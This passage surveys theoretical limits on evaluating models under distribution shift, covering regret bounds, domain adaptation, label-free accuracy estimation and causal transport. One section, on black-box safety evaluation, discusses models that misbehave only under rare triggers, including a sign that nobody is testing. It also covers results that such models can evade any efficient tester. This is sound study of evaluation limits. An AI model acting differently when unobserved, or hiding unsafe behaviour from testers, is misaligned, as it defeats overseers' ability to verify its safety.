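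Twenty yes-or-no design choices, for example, give about a million possible programs. If each choice adds a fixed amount to the score and the scorer has no noise, 20 tests of programs that make one choice each reveal all 20 amounts and so identify the best program. Without that structure, an evaluator who wants a guarantee has to test every program. Tests in the source can identify the best program in both cases, but the second case requires far more of them.

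### Two ideas that always occur together

Theorem 3.3 of Chen and colleagues concerns poor exploration. It is set in a single environment, so there is no shift between source and target. An *idea*, in their terms, is a high-level property that many different programs can share, such as the way a circle-packing program arranges its circles at the start. There are two candidate ideas, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and two hypotheses about which of them affects the score:

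$$F(p;\theta_i) = g\big(Z(p),\, z_i(p)\big), \qquad i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $Z(p)$ stands for the program's other ideas, and the function $g$ is the same under both hypotheses. If a program has both candidate ideas or neither, then $z_0(p) = z_1(p)$ and its expected score is the same under both hypotheses. A search that tries only such programs therefore produces the same distribution of records under both. If the best program differs between the hypotheses and leads by a margin $\Delta$ under each, the proof of the two-hypothesis theorem applies unchanged, and the search has expected regret of at least $\Delta/2$ under one of them.

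Chen and colleagues give the example of a search in which every circle-packing program uses the same starting arrangement and the same refinement step, so the scores cannot show which of the two accounts for the performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program with neither technique scores 0.6. One technique adds 0.3 and the other adds nothing, but each lowers the score by 0.1 because it uses up running time. A program with both techniques scores 0.7, whichever one works. A program with only the effective technique scores 0.8, and one with only the useless technique scores 0.5.

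A search that has tried only "both" and "neither" will probably choose "both", with a regret of 0.1. Repeating those tests any number of times would not show which technique to drop. But if the scorer has no noise, a single run of a program with only the starting arrangement would show this, because it would score either 0.8 or 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also prove that at least one of the two best programs must be of the kind the search never tries. If the hypotheses agreed on both programs, each program would score the same under either hypothesis, so the same program would win each time. A search that explores poorly can therefore miss the best program as well as the reason it works.

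The situation arises easily in evolutionary search, where new programs descend from the best ones so far and come to share their properties. When the best score stops improving in Chen and colleagues' system, a language model reads the eight highest-scoring programs and names properties they have in common. The system then steers the search towards programs that differ in those properties. The resulting comparisons don't always isolate the effect of one change, because a language model used to change one idea in a program may also change others.

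None of this helps with the exact theorem about transfer, whose hypotheses agree on every program in the source.

### Nearly indistinguishable hypotheses

Evaluators will often face hypotheses that differ slightly in the source, and the proof of the exact theorem extends to them.

Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between the transcript's distributions under the two hypotheses, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals 1 if one can always tell from the transcript which hypothesis is true. The final choice is part of the transcript, so the probability of choosing any particular system can differ by at most $\tau$ between the hypotheses.

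Write $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ for the distributions of the final choice under $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The policy names only one system, so

$$Q_0(p_0) \;\le\; Q_1(p_0) + \tau \;\le\; 1 - Q_1(p_1) + \tau.$$

The two probabilities of choosing correctly, $Q_0(p_0)$ and $Q_1(p_1)$, therefore add up to at most $1 + \tau$. In the exact case they added up to at most 1. As before, the expected regrets are at least $\Delta(1 - Q_0(p_0))$ and $\Delta(1 - Q_1(p_1))$. Their sum is at least $\Delta(1-\tau)$, and so

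$$\max_{i \in \{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}(1-\tau).$$

The distance $\tau$ depends on which tests the policy runs and on how many. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a short proof of a standard limit on how fast $\tau$ can grow with the number $m$ of independent tests. If the hypotheses are at distance $t$ on a single test, one can generate a pair of results, one from each hypothesis, that agree with probability $1-t$. All of $m$ independent pairs then agree with probability $(1-t)^m$. The distance between two distributions is at most the probability that paired draws from them differ, so $1 - \tau \ge (1-t)^m$.

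In the earlier choice between systems A and B, the margin is 0.30. Suppose one source test in 1,000 gives a result that is possible under only one of the hypotheses, and all other tests give the same results under both. The bound is then $0.15 \times 0.999^m$. It is tight because an evaluator can choose according to the decisive result if one appears and toss a coin otherwise.

A different pair of hypotheses has the same distance of 0.001 on each test but is far harder to separate. Suppose A's source accuracy is 90.0% under the A-stable hypothesis and 90.1% under the B-stable hypothesis. No single result is decisive, so the evaluator has to estimate A's source accuracy very precisely. The table compares the lower bounds on worst-case expected regret, using a normal approximation for the small difference in accuracy.

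| Independent source tests | One decisive test in 1,000 | Accuracy of 90.0% or 90.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.139 |
| 1,400,000 | almost 0 | 0.007 |

When the source results are identical, the bound stays at 0.150 on every row. An evaluator who can run only 3,000 tests learns almost nothing from the difference between 90.0% and 90.1%, so for her this case is practically as bad as non-identification. But she knows that more tests would help. If she also knows which one in every 1,000 tests is decisive, she can run it directly.

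### Conditions that are rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava applies this reasoning to safety tests in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except under some condition, called the trigger. It could be snow on the road, abusive language from users or a sign that nobody is testing. The trigger occurs in a share of at most $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least $\delta$ of deployment inputs. The *loss gap* $L$ is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs. The evaluator draws $m$ test inputs at random and estimates the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that the worst-case expected error is at least

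$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The two models differ only on trigger inputs, so a single test separates them by at most $\varepsilon$. After $m$ tests, the distance $\tau$ between them satisfies $1-\tau \ge (1-\varepsilon)^m$. Their losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$. A lemma then uses this gap and $\tau$ to bound the expected error, with a constant of 1/4.

The constant can be 1/2. For each possible record $h$ of the tests, take the smaller of the two probabilities $P_0(h)$ and $P_1(h)$. These smaller values add up to exactly $1 - \tau$. Let $\hat v(h)$ be the evaluator's estimate after seeing $h$, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the deployment losses of the safe and the unsafe model. Then the two expected errors add up to at least

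$$\sum_h \min\{P_0(h), P_1(h)\}\,\big(|\hat v(h) - R_0| + |\hat v(h) - R_1|\big) \;\ge\; \delta L\,(1-\tau),$$

because the distances from an estimate to $R_0$ and $R_1$ cannot add up to less than the gap between them. One of the expected errors is therefore at least $(\delta L/2)(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Srivastava's lemma loses a factor of two because it counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. An estimate exactly at the midpoint is wrong by half the gap under both hypotheses, but the lemma counts that error under only one of them.

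A self-driving car might meet snow on one test trip in 1,000. Srivastava mentions a customer in a snowy region, for whom $\delta$ is close to 1. If the unsafe car fails on 30% of snowy trips and on no others, $L$ is 0.30, and the customer's failure rate is either 0 or 0.30. After 1,000 test trips, Srivastava's bound on the expected error is 0.028, and the doubled bound is 0.055.

This figure is the highest that can be proved for the two-model problem. Srivastava assumes that the models' outputs never coincide on trigger inputs, so an evaluator can identify the car from a single snowy trip, perhaps because the unsafe car brakes differently in snow. An evaluator who reports 0.15 until the first snowy trip, and the right answer afterwards, has an expected error of exactly $0.15 \times 0.999^m$. This settles the two-model case of a question about matching upper bounds that Srivastava leaves open.

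The evaluator's wait for snow depends only on $\varepsilon$, while the deployment rate $\delta$ determines how much damage a missed trigger does. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first snowy trip takes 1,000 trips on average, and Srivastava calculates that 2,996 trips are enough for a 95% chance of at least one. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ equals 1 for every $m$, so the error never falls below $\delta L/2$. Liu makes the same distinction for AI agents in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. If the evaluation can never reach the situations in which an agent misbehaves, a safe and an unsafe agent can produce identical transcripts. If it reaches them with probability $\varepsilon$, reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes.

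Evaluators need not draw their tests at random. An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in light of earlier outputs and can go looking for the trigger. For this case Srivastava's bound is only

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon).$$

With the figures from the snow example and 100 tests, this bound is about 0.00007, compared with 0.068 for random draws. It is small because the unsafe model does little harm in this construction, not because adaptive testing nearly solves the problem. The proof scatters the trigger inputs at random over all possible inputs, so any input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, however the evaluator picks it. A clever search therefore gains little, because 100 tests have at most a 10% chance of hitting a trigger and random draws already achieve 9.5%. But triggers scattered in this way also make up, on average, only a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment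 inputs, so the models' expected losses in deployment differ by $\varepsilon L$ instead of $\delta L$.

The larger gap returns if real users concentrate on the trigger inputs and the evaluator doesn't know it. The argument with the constant 1/2 then gives a bound of $(\delta L/2)(1-m\varepsilon)$, or 0.135 with the same figures. Srivastava obtains a large gap with a different argument, proving under standard cryptographic assumptions that some models can misbehave throughout deployment while no efficient black-box tester can tell them from safe ones. All these are worst-case results, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply that models from ordinary training contain such triggers.

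### Errors hidden among untested inputs

Some claims about a system concern every input, so a good average is not enough. Someone who says that a model can add usually means that it gets every sum right. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask how many tests it takes to check such a claim. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, of which there are $2^n$, and the evaluator wants to know the number of inputs on which the model fails, to within $M$. They prove that if

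$$m\,(2M+1) \;\le\; 2^{\,n-2},$$

no evaluator with $m$ tests can guarantee a correct answer with a probability of 2/3, even if each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

The proof again compares two equally likely cases. Either the model is perfect, or it fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs in a random position. If the model is faulty, $m$ tests hit the block with probability at most $m(2M+1)/2^n$, which is no more than 1/4. If they all miss, the evaluator sees only passes, just as with a perfect model. No estimate is within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$, so any estimate the evaluator reports after seeing only passes is wrong for one of the two models. The overall probability of a wrong answer is at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$, which is more than a third.

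Two 32-bit numbers take up 64 bits, so there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs to add. Because there are so many, an evaluator who tests a trillion of them still cannot reliably report the total number of wrong answers to within a million.

The problem remains even if we consider only simple models, because the faulty model only has to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers, which a small circuit of logic gates can do. Wu and colleagues point out that the result holds even when the number of tests exceeds the length of a complete description of the model.

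This is a shortage of tests rather than non-identification, because testing every input would give the exact count, though no budget could cover enough tests. Average accuracy, by contrast, is easy to estimate in this example. Two million wrong sums are about one in nine trillion, which hardly matters to someone who adds random numbers but matters a great deal to a firm whose accounts fall within the faulty block, just as snow matters to the customer in the snowy region.

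A suitable restriction on how the model works can make the problem easy. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, the chance that 20 random tests fail to expose a wrong one is about one in a million. The tests are this powerful only because she already knows that the model computes a parity function.

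### What more computing power can repair

Sosa and Betancourt prove that computing power cannot repair non-identification. They show that if two hypotheses give the data the same distribution at every sample size but imply different values of the quantity being estimated, no estimation method converges to the right value under both.

The proof is similar to the earlier one for estimates of a single system's performance. If the two possible values are 0.90 and 0.60, no estimate can be within 0.10 of both. The data have the same distribution under either hypothesis, so the probability that the estimate is within 0.10 of 0.90 and the probability that it is within 0.10 of 0.60 add up to at most 1 at any sample size. A method that converged under both hypotheses would need both probabilities to approach 1 as the sample grows, so no such method exists.

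The proposition covers any rule that turns data into an estimate, including rules that no existing machine could carry out, so it applies even to an evaluator with unlimited computing power. The two-hypothesis theorem also applies to such an evaluator, because it places no limit on how much a policy may compute between tests.

Sosa and Betancourt accept that computing power reduces numerical, optimization and search errors when the problem is well specified. This helps with both sampling error and poor exploration. When the source is a simulator, more computing power allows more runs and a wider search for inputs on which two hypotheses disagree. An AI system may also suggest rival hypotheses that the evaluator missed. In the hospital example, it might notice the stamps and propose the marker hypothesis. But if every benchmark image with a patch has a stamp and nobody can edit the images,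 the system could not use results on those images to show whether the hypothesis is true.

Sosa and Betancourt list ways to resolve the problem: getting new information about the design, making stronger assumptions, using external evidence, choosing a different target quantity, or reporting all the values that remain possible. For the hospital, that could mean testing the model on the hospital's own patients, assuming with good reason that the model does not rely on the stamps, or reporting that the model's accuracy there is either 88% or 60%.

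## What unlabelled data from the target can and cannot settle

So far the evaluator has seen nothing from the target environment. But a real hospital has thousands of its own X-rays and may lack only confirmed diagnoses for them. Such data are *unlabelled*, meaning they contain inputs without the correct answers. An evaluator who has them can see what kinds of image occur at the hospital and run the model on them, but she can't tell which of its answers are right.

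This is enough to decide between the lung and marker hypotheses. The model flags no hospital patients under the marker hypothesis, but at least 28% of them under the lung hypothesis, because 40% have pneumonia and it gets only 12% of patients wrong. If it flags none of 20 randomly chosen hospital images, the evaluator can nearly rule out the lung hypothesis, under which the probability of that result is at most about one in 700.

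Unlabelled target data don't help her choose between system A, which reads feature $u$, and system B, which reads feature $v$. She can see that the features disagree in 42% of target cases, which should worry her. But under both the A-stable and B-stable hypotheses, only $u$ is positive in 21% of cases, only $v$ in 21%, both in 29% and neither in 29%. The proof of the two-hypothesis theorem still works when the transcript includes target inputs, so her worst-case expected regret is still at least 0.15. Unlabelled target data can separate two hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different distributions of target inputs or different system behaviour on those inputs.

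### Three assumptions about source and target

In *domain adaptation*, a learner has labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target, and must produce a classifier for the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers had used to justify this:

- **Covariate shift.** As before, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both environments.
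- **Small divergence.** The inputs are distributed similarly. Take any two classifiers from a class fixed in advance, and compare the share of source inputs on which they disagree with the share of target inputs on which they disagree. The divergence $d$ is the largest difference between these shares (some authors double it).
- **A shared good classifier.** Some classifier in the class has a low error rate in both environments. The sum of its two error rates, for the best such classifier, is $\lambda$.

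Small divergence and a shared good classifier are sufficient together. Earlier work had shown that every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{target error}(h) \;\le\; \text{source error}(h) + d + \lambda.$$

A classifier with a source error of 5% therefore has a target error of at most 12% if $d$ is 4 points and $\lambda$ is 3 points. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, small divergence and a shared good classifier. Covariate shift combined with only one of them guarantees nothing.

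The construction for covariate shift and small divergence uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from left to right. Source cases, all negative, fall only on odd-numbered points, and target cases fall only on even-numbered points. The available classifiers are thresholds, which label cases positive to the left of some point and negative from that point on. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch of line between them. The numbers of odd and even points in any such stretch differ by at most one, so the divergence is at most 0.2 percentage points. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both environments.

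The learner's data look the same whether the target cases are all positive or all negative. If its classifier labels a share $a$ of the target points positive, its error is $1-a$ when they are all positive and $a$ when they are all negative. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, however large the samples. Yet under each labelling, some threshold classifies the target perfectly. Requiring that a single threshold do well in both the source and the target would exclude the all-positive labelling, because no threshold can reject nearly all the odd points and accept nearly all the even ones.

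Covariate shift and a shared good classifier may not be enough to tell the learner which classifier to use if the target lies in a region that the source hardly covers. Suppose source cases are positive on the first 97% of the line, negative on the next 2% and positive on the last 1%. All target cases fall in that last 1%, on points that alternate with the source points, so covariate shift holds whether the target cases are all positive or all negative. If they are positive, the rule "always positive" is wrong on 2% of source cases and no target cases. If they are negative, the rule "positive up to the 97% mark, negative after it" is wrong on 1% of source cases and no target cases. A good shared classifier exists either way, but the learner cannot tell which of the two it needs.

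These are worst cases. A radiologist could reasonably rule them out by assuming that diagnoses don't alternate between neighbouring images like this, but covariate shift doesn't include that assumption. As for the sufficient pair, an evaluator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, but she needs target labels to estimate $\lambda$. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists about two dozen entries for bounds of this general kind and marks most of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

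### One test, two estimates of its accuracy

An evaluator often already has a classifier and only wants to know its accuracy in the target. For example, a screening test for a disease might flag 90% of positives and 30% of negatives in the source, where half the cases are positive. It flags 60% of all cases there, and its accuracy is 80%. In the target it flags 75% of cases, and nobody knows which of those flags are correct.

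Suppose covariate shift holds, with the flag as the input. In the source, 75% of flagged cases are positive and 87.5% of unflagged cases are negative. Under this assumption, the same rates hold in the target, so accuracy there is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.875$, or 78.1%.

Under label shift, the test's rates of 90% and 30% carry over. The share $\pi$ of positives must then satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.75$, so $\pi = 0.75$. Accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.7$, or 85%.

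So the same data imply that the test has become worse under one assumption and better under the other. Without any assumptions, accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if the test is wrong in every case, to 100%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. Suppose the evaluator knows the exact source distribution of inputs and labels, and the target distribution of inputs. She can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if her assumptions, together with this knowledge, determine the probability of each target label given the input (Proposition 1).

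One direction is simple, because someone who knows those probabilities can compute the accuracy of anything. For the other, suppose two accounts of the target labels fit everything she knows, and let $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ be the probabilities they give to a positive label for input $x$. Build a classifier that answers "positive" exactly where $p(x) > p'(x)$. Its accuracy under the first account exceeds its accuracy under the second by

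$$\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\,\lvert p(x) - p'(x)\rvert,$$

which is greater than zero if the accounts differ on inputs that occur in the target. This classifier's accuracy is therefore not identified.

It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, mixed in different proportions in the source and the target. The target inputs fit label shift and covariate shift equally well, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption will get it wrong under the other.

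They also claim that the two estimates differ for every classifier, which is too strong. Take a test that flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in a source where half the cases are positive. Its accuracy in the target is 80% under either label shift or covariate shift, whatever share of target cases it flags. In their own example, the two estimates also agree for a classifier that divides the line midway between the two curves, if the classes are equally common in the source. The corollary still holds, since it only needs some classifier for which the estimates differ. The exception explains why Proposition 1 is about arbitrary classifiers, since the accuracy of a particular one can be identified even when the target labels are not.

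Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the test with rates of 90% and 30% must flag between 30% and 90% of target cases, so a flag rate of 95% would rule out label shift. A flag rate of 75% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, but the share of positives would be 75% under label shift and 59.4% under covariate shift. An evaluator with an outside estimate of how common the disease is could therefore tell them apart without any individual diagnoses.

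### Importance weighting and overlap

*Importance weighting* turns an assumption about the shift into an estimate of target accuracy. The evaluator weights each labelled source case by how common such cases are in the target relative to the source, then computes the weighted accuracy. Under covariate shift the weight is $w(x) = P_{\text{target}}(x)/P_{\text{source}}(x)$. For the screening test this is $0.75/0.60 = 1.25$ for flagged cases and $0.25/0.40 = 0.625$ for unflagged ones. Under label shift the weight depends on the label instead, and is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ for positives and $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for negatives.

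| Cases among 100 from the source | Test is right | Weight under covariate shift | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 flagged positives | yes | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 15 flagged negatives | no | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 unflagged positives | no | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| 35 unflagged negatives | yes | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Weighted accuracy | | 78.1% | 85% |

To see why the weights are correct under covariate shift, write $c(x,y)$ for 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weighted source average is

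$$\sum_{x,y} P_{\text{source}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}\,c(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{target}}(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,c(x,y).$$

The source probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is target accuracy. This requires overlap, meaning that $P_{\text{source}}(x)$ is positive for every input that occurs in the target.

No benchmark image shows a patch without a stamp, so the formula divides by zero for such an image. Stamped images get a weight of zero because the hospital has none. If 40% of the hospital's images show a patch, the weighted average covers only the other 60% and leaves out the patients for whom the lung and marker hypotheses disagree. An evaluator can detect this because the weights average 0.6 over the source, whereas they would average 1 with full overlap.

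Overlap can also exist formally but be of little use. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still work if every target input has some very small probability in the source. Unlimited source data would then reveal the labels, but any realistic sample would be too small to contain the informative cases. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that weighted estimates have high variance when overlap is thin. If only 1% of source cases resemble the target, 10,000 source tests are worth about 100. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of the cases needed can be unlabelled target cases, which are much cheaper to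 collect.

The accuracy estimate also depends on the choice of input, because covariate shift can hold for the full input and fail for a summary of it, as Johansson and colleagues point out. Suppose half of the flagged source cases have clear images, of which 95% are positive, and half have faint ones, of which 55% are positive. Then 75% of flagged source cases are positive, as before. In the target, 15% of all cases are flagged with a clear image and 60% with a faint one. If covariate shift holds for images, and unflagged cases are negative as often as before, accuracy is 69.1%. An evaluator who looked only at the flags would still report 78.1%.

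This is a problem for methods that look for a summary with the same distribution in both environments. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which cases are points in a square, and those in the upper half are positive. Source cases lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target cases only in the other two. Height has the same distribution in source and target, and so does horizontal position. "Upper is positive" and "left is positive" are both perfect rules in the source, but in the target the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Matching the distributions therefore gives no reason to prefer the first rule.

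Weighting can even do harm if the covariate shift assumption is false. Ben-David and colleagues use the line whose last 1% is positive in the source and contains all the target cases, this time without the alternating points. Ordinary training puts the threshold at the 97% mark, where source error is lowest, and labels every target case negative. Weighted training uses only the last 1% and labels every target case positive. The learner's data are the same whether covariate shift holds or the labels in that region have flipped, but weighting raises target accuracy from 0% to 100% in the first case and lowers it from 100% to 0% in the second.

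### When inputs and labels both shift

Label shift is solvable because the screening test flags positives and negatives at different rates. If it flagged 60% of each, it would flag 60% of target cases whatever the share of positives, so the flag rate couldn't be used to estimate that share. The same idea works for some shifts that are neither covariate nor label shift.

Suppose the test flags 90% of positives and 30% of negatives among old patients, but 80% and 10% among young ones. In the source, half the patients are young, and half of each age group is positive. In the target, 40% of patients are young, and the test flags 24% of the young and 75% of the old. If the test's rates within each age group carry over to the target, the evaluator can calculate that 20% of the young and 75% of the old are positive. Accuracy is then 88% for the young, 85% for the old and 86.2% overall. Assuming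 covariate shift, with age and flag as inputs, would give an overall estimate of 80.3%, while assuming label shift and using only the overall flag rate would give 82.7%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that target error is identified without target labels when the groups are known and only the class proportions within them and the mix of groups change.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, do not require the evaluator to know which features shifted. Under their assumption of *sparse joint shift*, the joint distribution of the label and at most $m$ features may change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those $m$ features, stays fixed. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Over two years the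 rate of leaving rises in some states and falls in others, but within each state the customers who leave look much as they did before, and so do those who stay. Sparse joint shift includes label shift ($m = 0$) and covariate shift that affects only a few features.

They prove that the target distribution is identified if a *linear independence* condition holds. Roughly, across the features that did not shift, no label's pattern can be a weighted sum of the other labels' patterns. Since the evaluator doesn't know which features shifted, this must hold for every candidate set of up to $m$ shifted features. Some features must be left over after removing both the true set and a rival one, so if $m$ features shifted, there must be more than $2m$ in total. Age and flag alone would not be enough if either might have shifted.

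Their method, SEES, searches for weights that depend on the label and at most $m$ features and that make the source inputs match the target inputs. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves identification for another model of shift, again by assuming linear independence. In each case, the assumption about what stays fixed makes the unlabelled data informative. Chen, Zaharia and Zou note that if source and target inputs have identical distributions, performance appears unchanged when judged from the inputs alone, even though the labels may have changed completely.

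### Methods for estimating accuracy without labels

Practical methods often use the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). If a model is wrong on 20% of source cases, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 20% of the model's source answers fall below. If 35% of the model's target answers fall below the same threshold, ATC predicts 65% accuracy on the target. Across a range of image and language datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

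That is good evidence that confidence tracks accuracy in many of the shifts that researchers study, but ATC still depends on assumptions, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Under a concept shift like the COVID-19 example, the model's accuracy could fall while the images and its confidence stayed exactly the same, so ATC's estimate would not change.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the accuracy of image classifiers and explicitly assumes covariate shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator to estimate a model's performance from the difference between statistics of its behaviour on its training data and on the unlabelled target data. However well trained, this evaluator gives the same estimate for two targets with identical inputs but different labels.

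*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether label-free estimates can at least show where a model does better or worse. Large language models were used to predict which answers were wrong for four classifiers across 15 domains from two text datasets. Ranking the domains by these predicted errors agreed with true accuracy more closely and consistently than ranking them by measures of how far the data had drifted. The rankings were most reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. An evaluator without target labels cannot check this match, so she has to trust that the language model's predictions are accurate enough in the new domain to substitute for labels.

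Unlabelled data can also reveal more when it comes from places where the outcome is known to be common or rare. Suppose 80% of patients at one target clinic are ill and 40% at another, and the test flags 70% and 40% of all patients respectively. If the test flags the same share of ill patients at both clinics, and the same share of healthy patients, solving two equations shows that it flags 85% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. This requires no individual diagnoses and no assumption about the source. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) trains classifiers with pairs of unlabelled datasets whose class proportions differ in this way. The method's stated advantage is that it needs no assumption about the type of shift, which unlabelled data generally cannot reveal. However, the two target datasets must have the same distribution of inputs within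 each class.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which should include the right one equally reliably for every class. It finds that when the shift is unrestricted, source labels and unlabelled target inputs do not identify the distributions this requires, but a sample of target labels does.

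### Decision gates in biological screens

A biological screen may test thousands of compounds, and a laboratory can't afford to measure all of them repeatedly. Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026), in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, study *gates*, learned rules for deciding from an initial measurement whether to order more. Before a gate replaces the laboratory's fixed plan, they want a certificate that it will rarely order useless measurements, find enough of the useful ones and be worth its cost.

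Their Proposition 6 concerns a certificate based on source outcomes and unlabelled target data, when nothing restricts how target outcomes depend on the inputs. For every target in which the gate meets all the criteria, there is another with the same evidence in which it fails. The certificate depends only on that evidence, so it approves the gate with the same probability in both. If it must approve bad gates at most 5% of the time, it can approve good ones at most 5% of the time too, which the laboratory could match by ignoring the evidence and approving one gate in 20 at random.

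In the proof's adverse target, most or all outcomes are impossible to evaluate, which counts as failure under the paper's worst-case rules. The result doesn't depend on those rules. Suppose instead that every follow-up measurement succeeds, but none that the gate orders gives the laboratory new information. The initial measurements are the same as in the favourable target, and the gate fails because it has no positive value.

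Bi and colleagues present the proposition as a special case of known results on domain adaptation, and they note that a gate built from source data may still do well in a particular target. But they show that the only deterministic gate guaranteed to limit useless follow-ups in every possible target is one that never orders any. A randomized gate held to the 7.5% limit from their study of cell images could order a follow-up for any given compound at most 7.5% of the time, however promising the compound looked.

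## Assumptions that link the two environments

The two-hypothesis theorem no longer applies if the evaluator can rule out one of the two hypotheses. A linking assumption lets her do this without running any tests in the target. Covariate shift and label shift are both linking assumptions, and so is the claim that a model ignores the stamps on its X-rays. (Weaker assumptions limit only the size of a shift, and so leave a range of possible values.)

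Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that researchers writing about whether findings hold elsewhere mostly list "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely state the assumptions that would permit a transfer. They think researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing threats looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

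For chatbots, such assumptions may have to cover both how users respond and who judges the answers. Mukundan and colleagues point out that what a user types next depends on the model's last answer and the interface's design, so a record of past conversations does not identify the process that will produce future ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that the people who judge the answers can also differ between laboratory and deployment.

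### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Every variable has a *mechanism*, a rule that sets its value from chance and from the variables with arrows into it. A *selection diagram* adds nodes labelled $S$, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between source and target. If a variable has no arrow from an $S$ node, the researcher assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

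In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of young patients and 50% of old patients recover with the treatment. Los Angeles is 70% young, so 71% of its patients would recover if everyone took the treatment. New York is 40% young. If $S$ points only to age, New York's recovery rate would be

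$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z) = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.62.$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ is recovery, $z$ is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The expression $do(x)$ means that researchers assign the treatment, as in a trial, rather than just observing people who choose it.

To derive the formula, we first split New York's recovery rate by age group. We then replace the rate in each group with the one from Los Angeles, since nothing else that differs between the cities affects recovery once age and treatment are fixed. Finally, we weight these rates by New York's ordinary age distribution, since a treatment doesn't change anyone's age. Every remaining term comes from either the Los Angeles trial or New York's population records. The *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting such expressions, shows which replacements are valid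 for a given diagram.

The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but the diagram also gives a reason for weighting by age. Suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded whether patients spoke fluent English, which does not itself affect recovery. In Los Angeles, 40% of the young and 90% of the old are fluent, or 55% overall. In New York, 70% are fluent. These figures fit two explanations. New York might be older, in which case recovery would be 62%, as before. Or it might have the same age mix as Los Angeles but a higher rate of fluency among the young, in which case recovery would be 71%. Weighting the trial by fluency gives 69%, which is wrong under either explanation, because fluent patients in the two cities differ in age.

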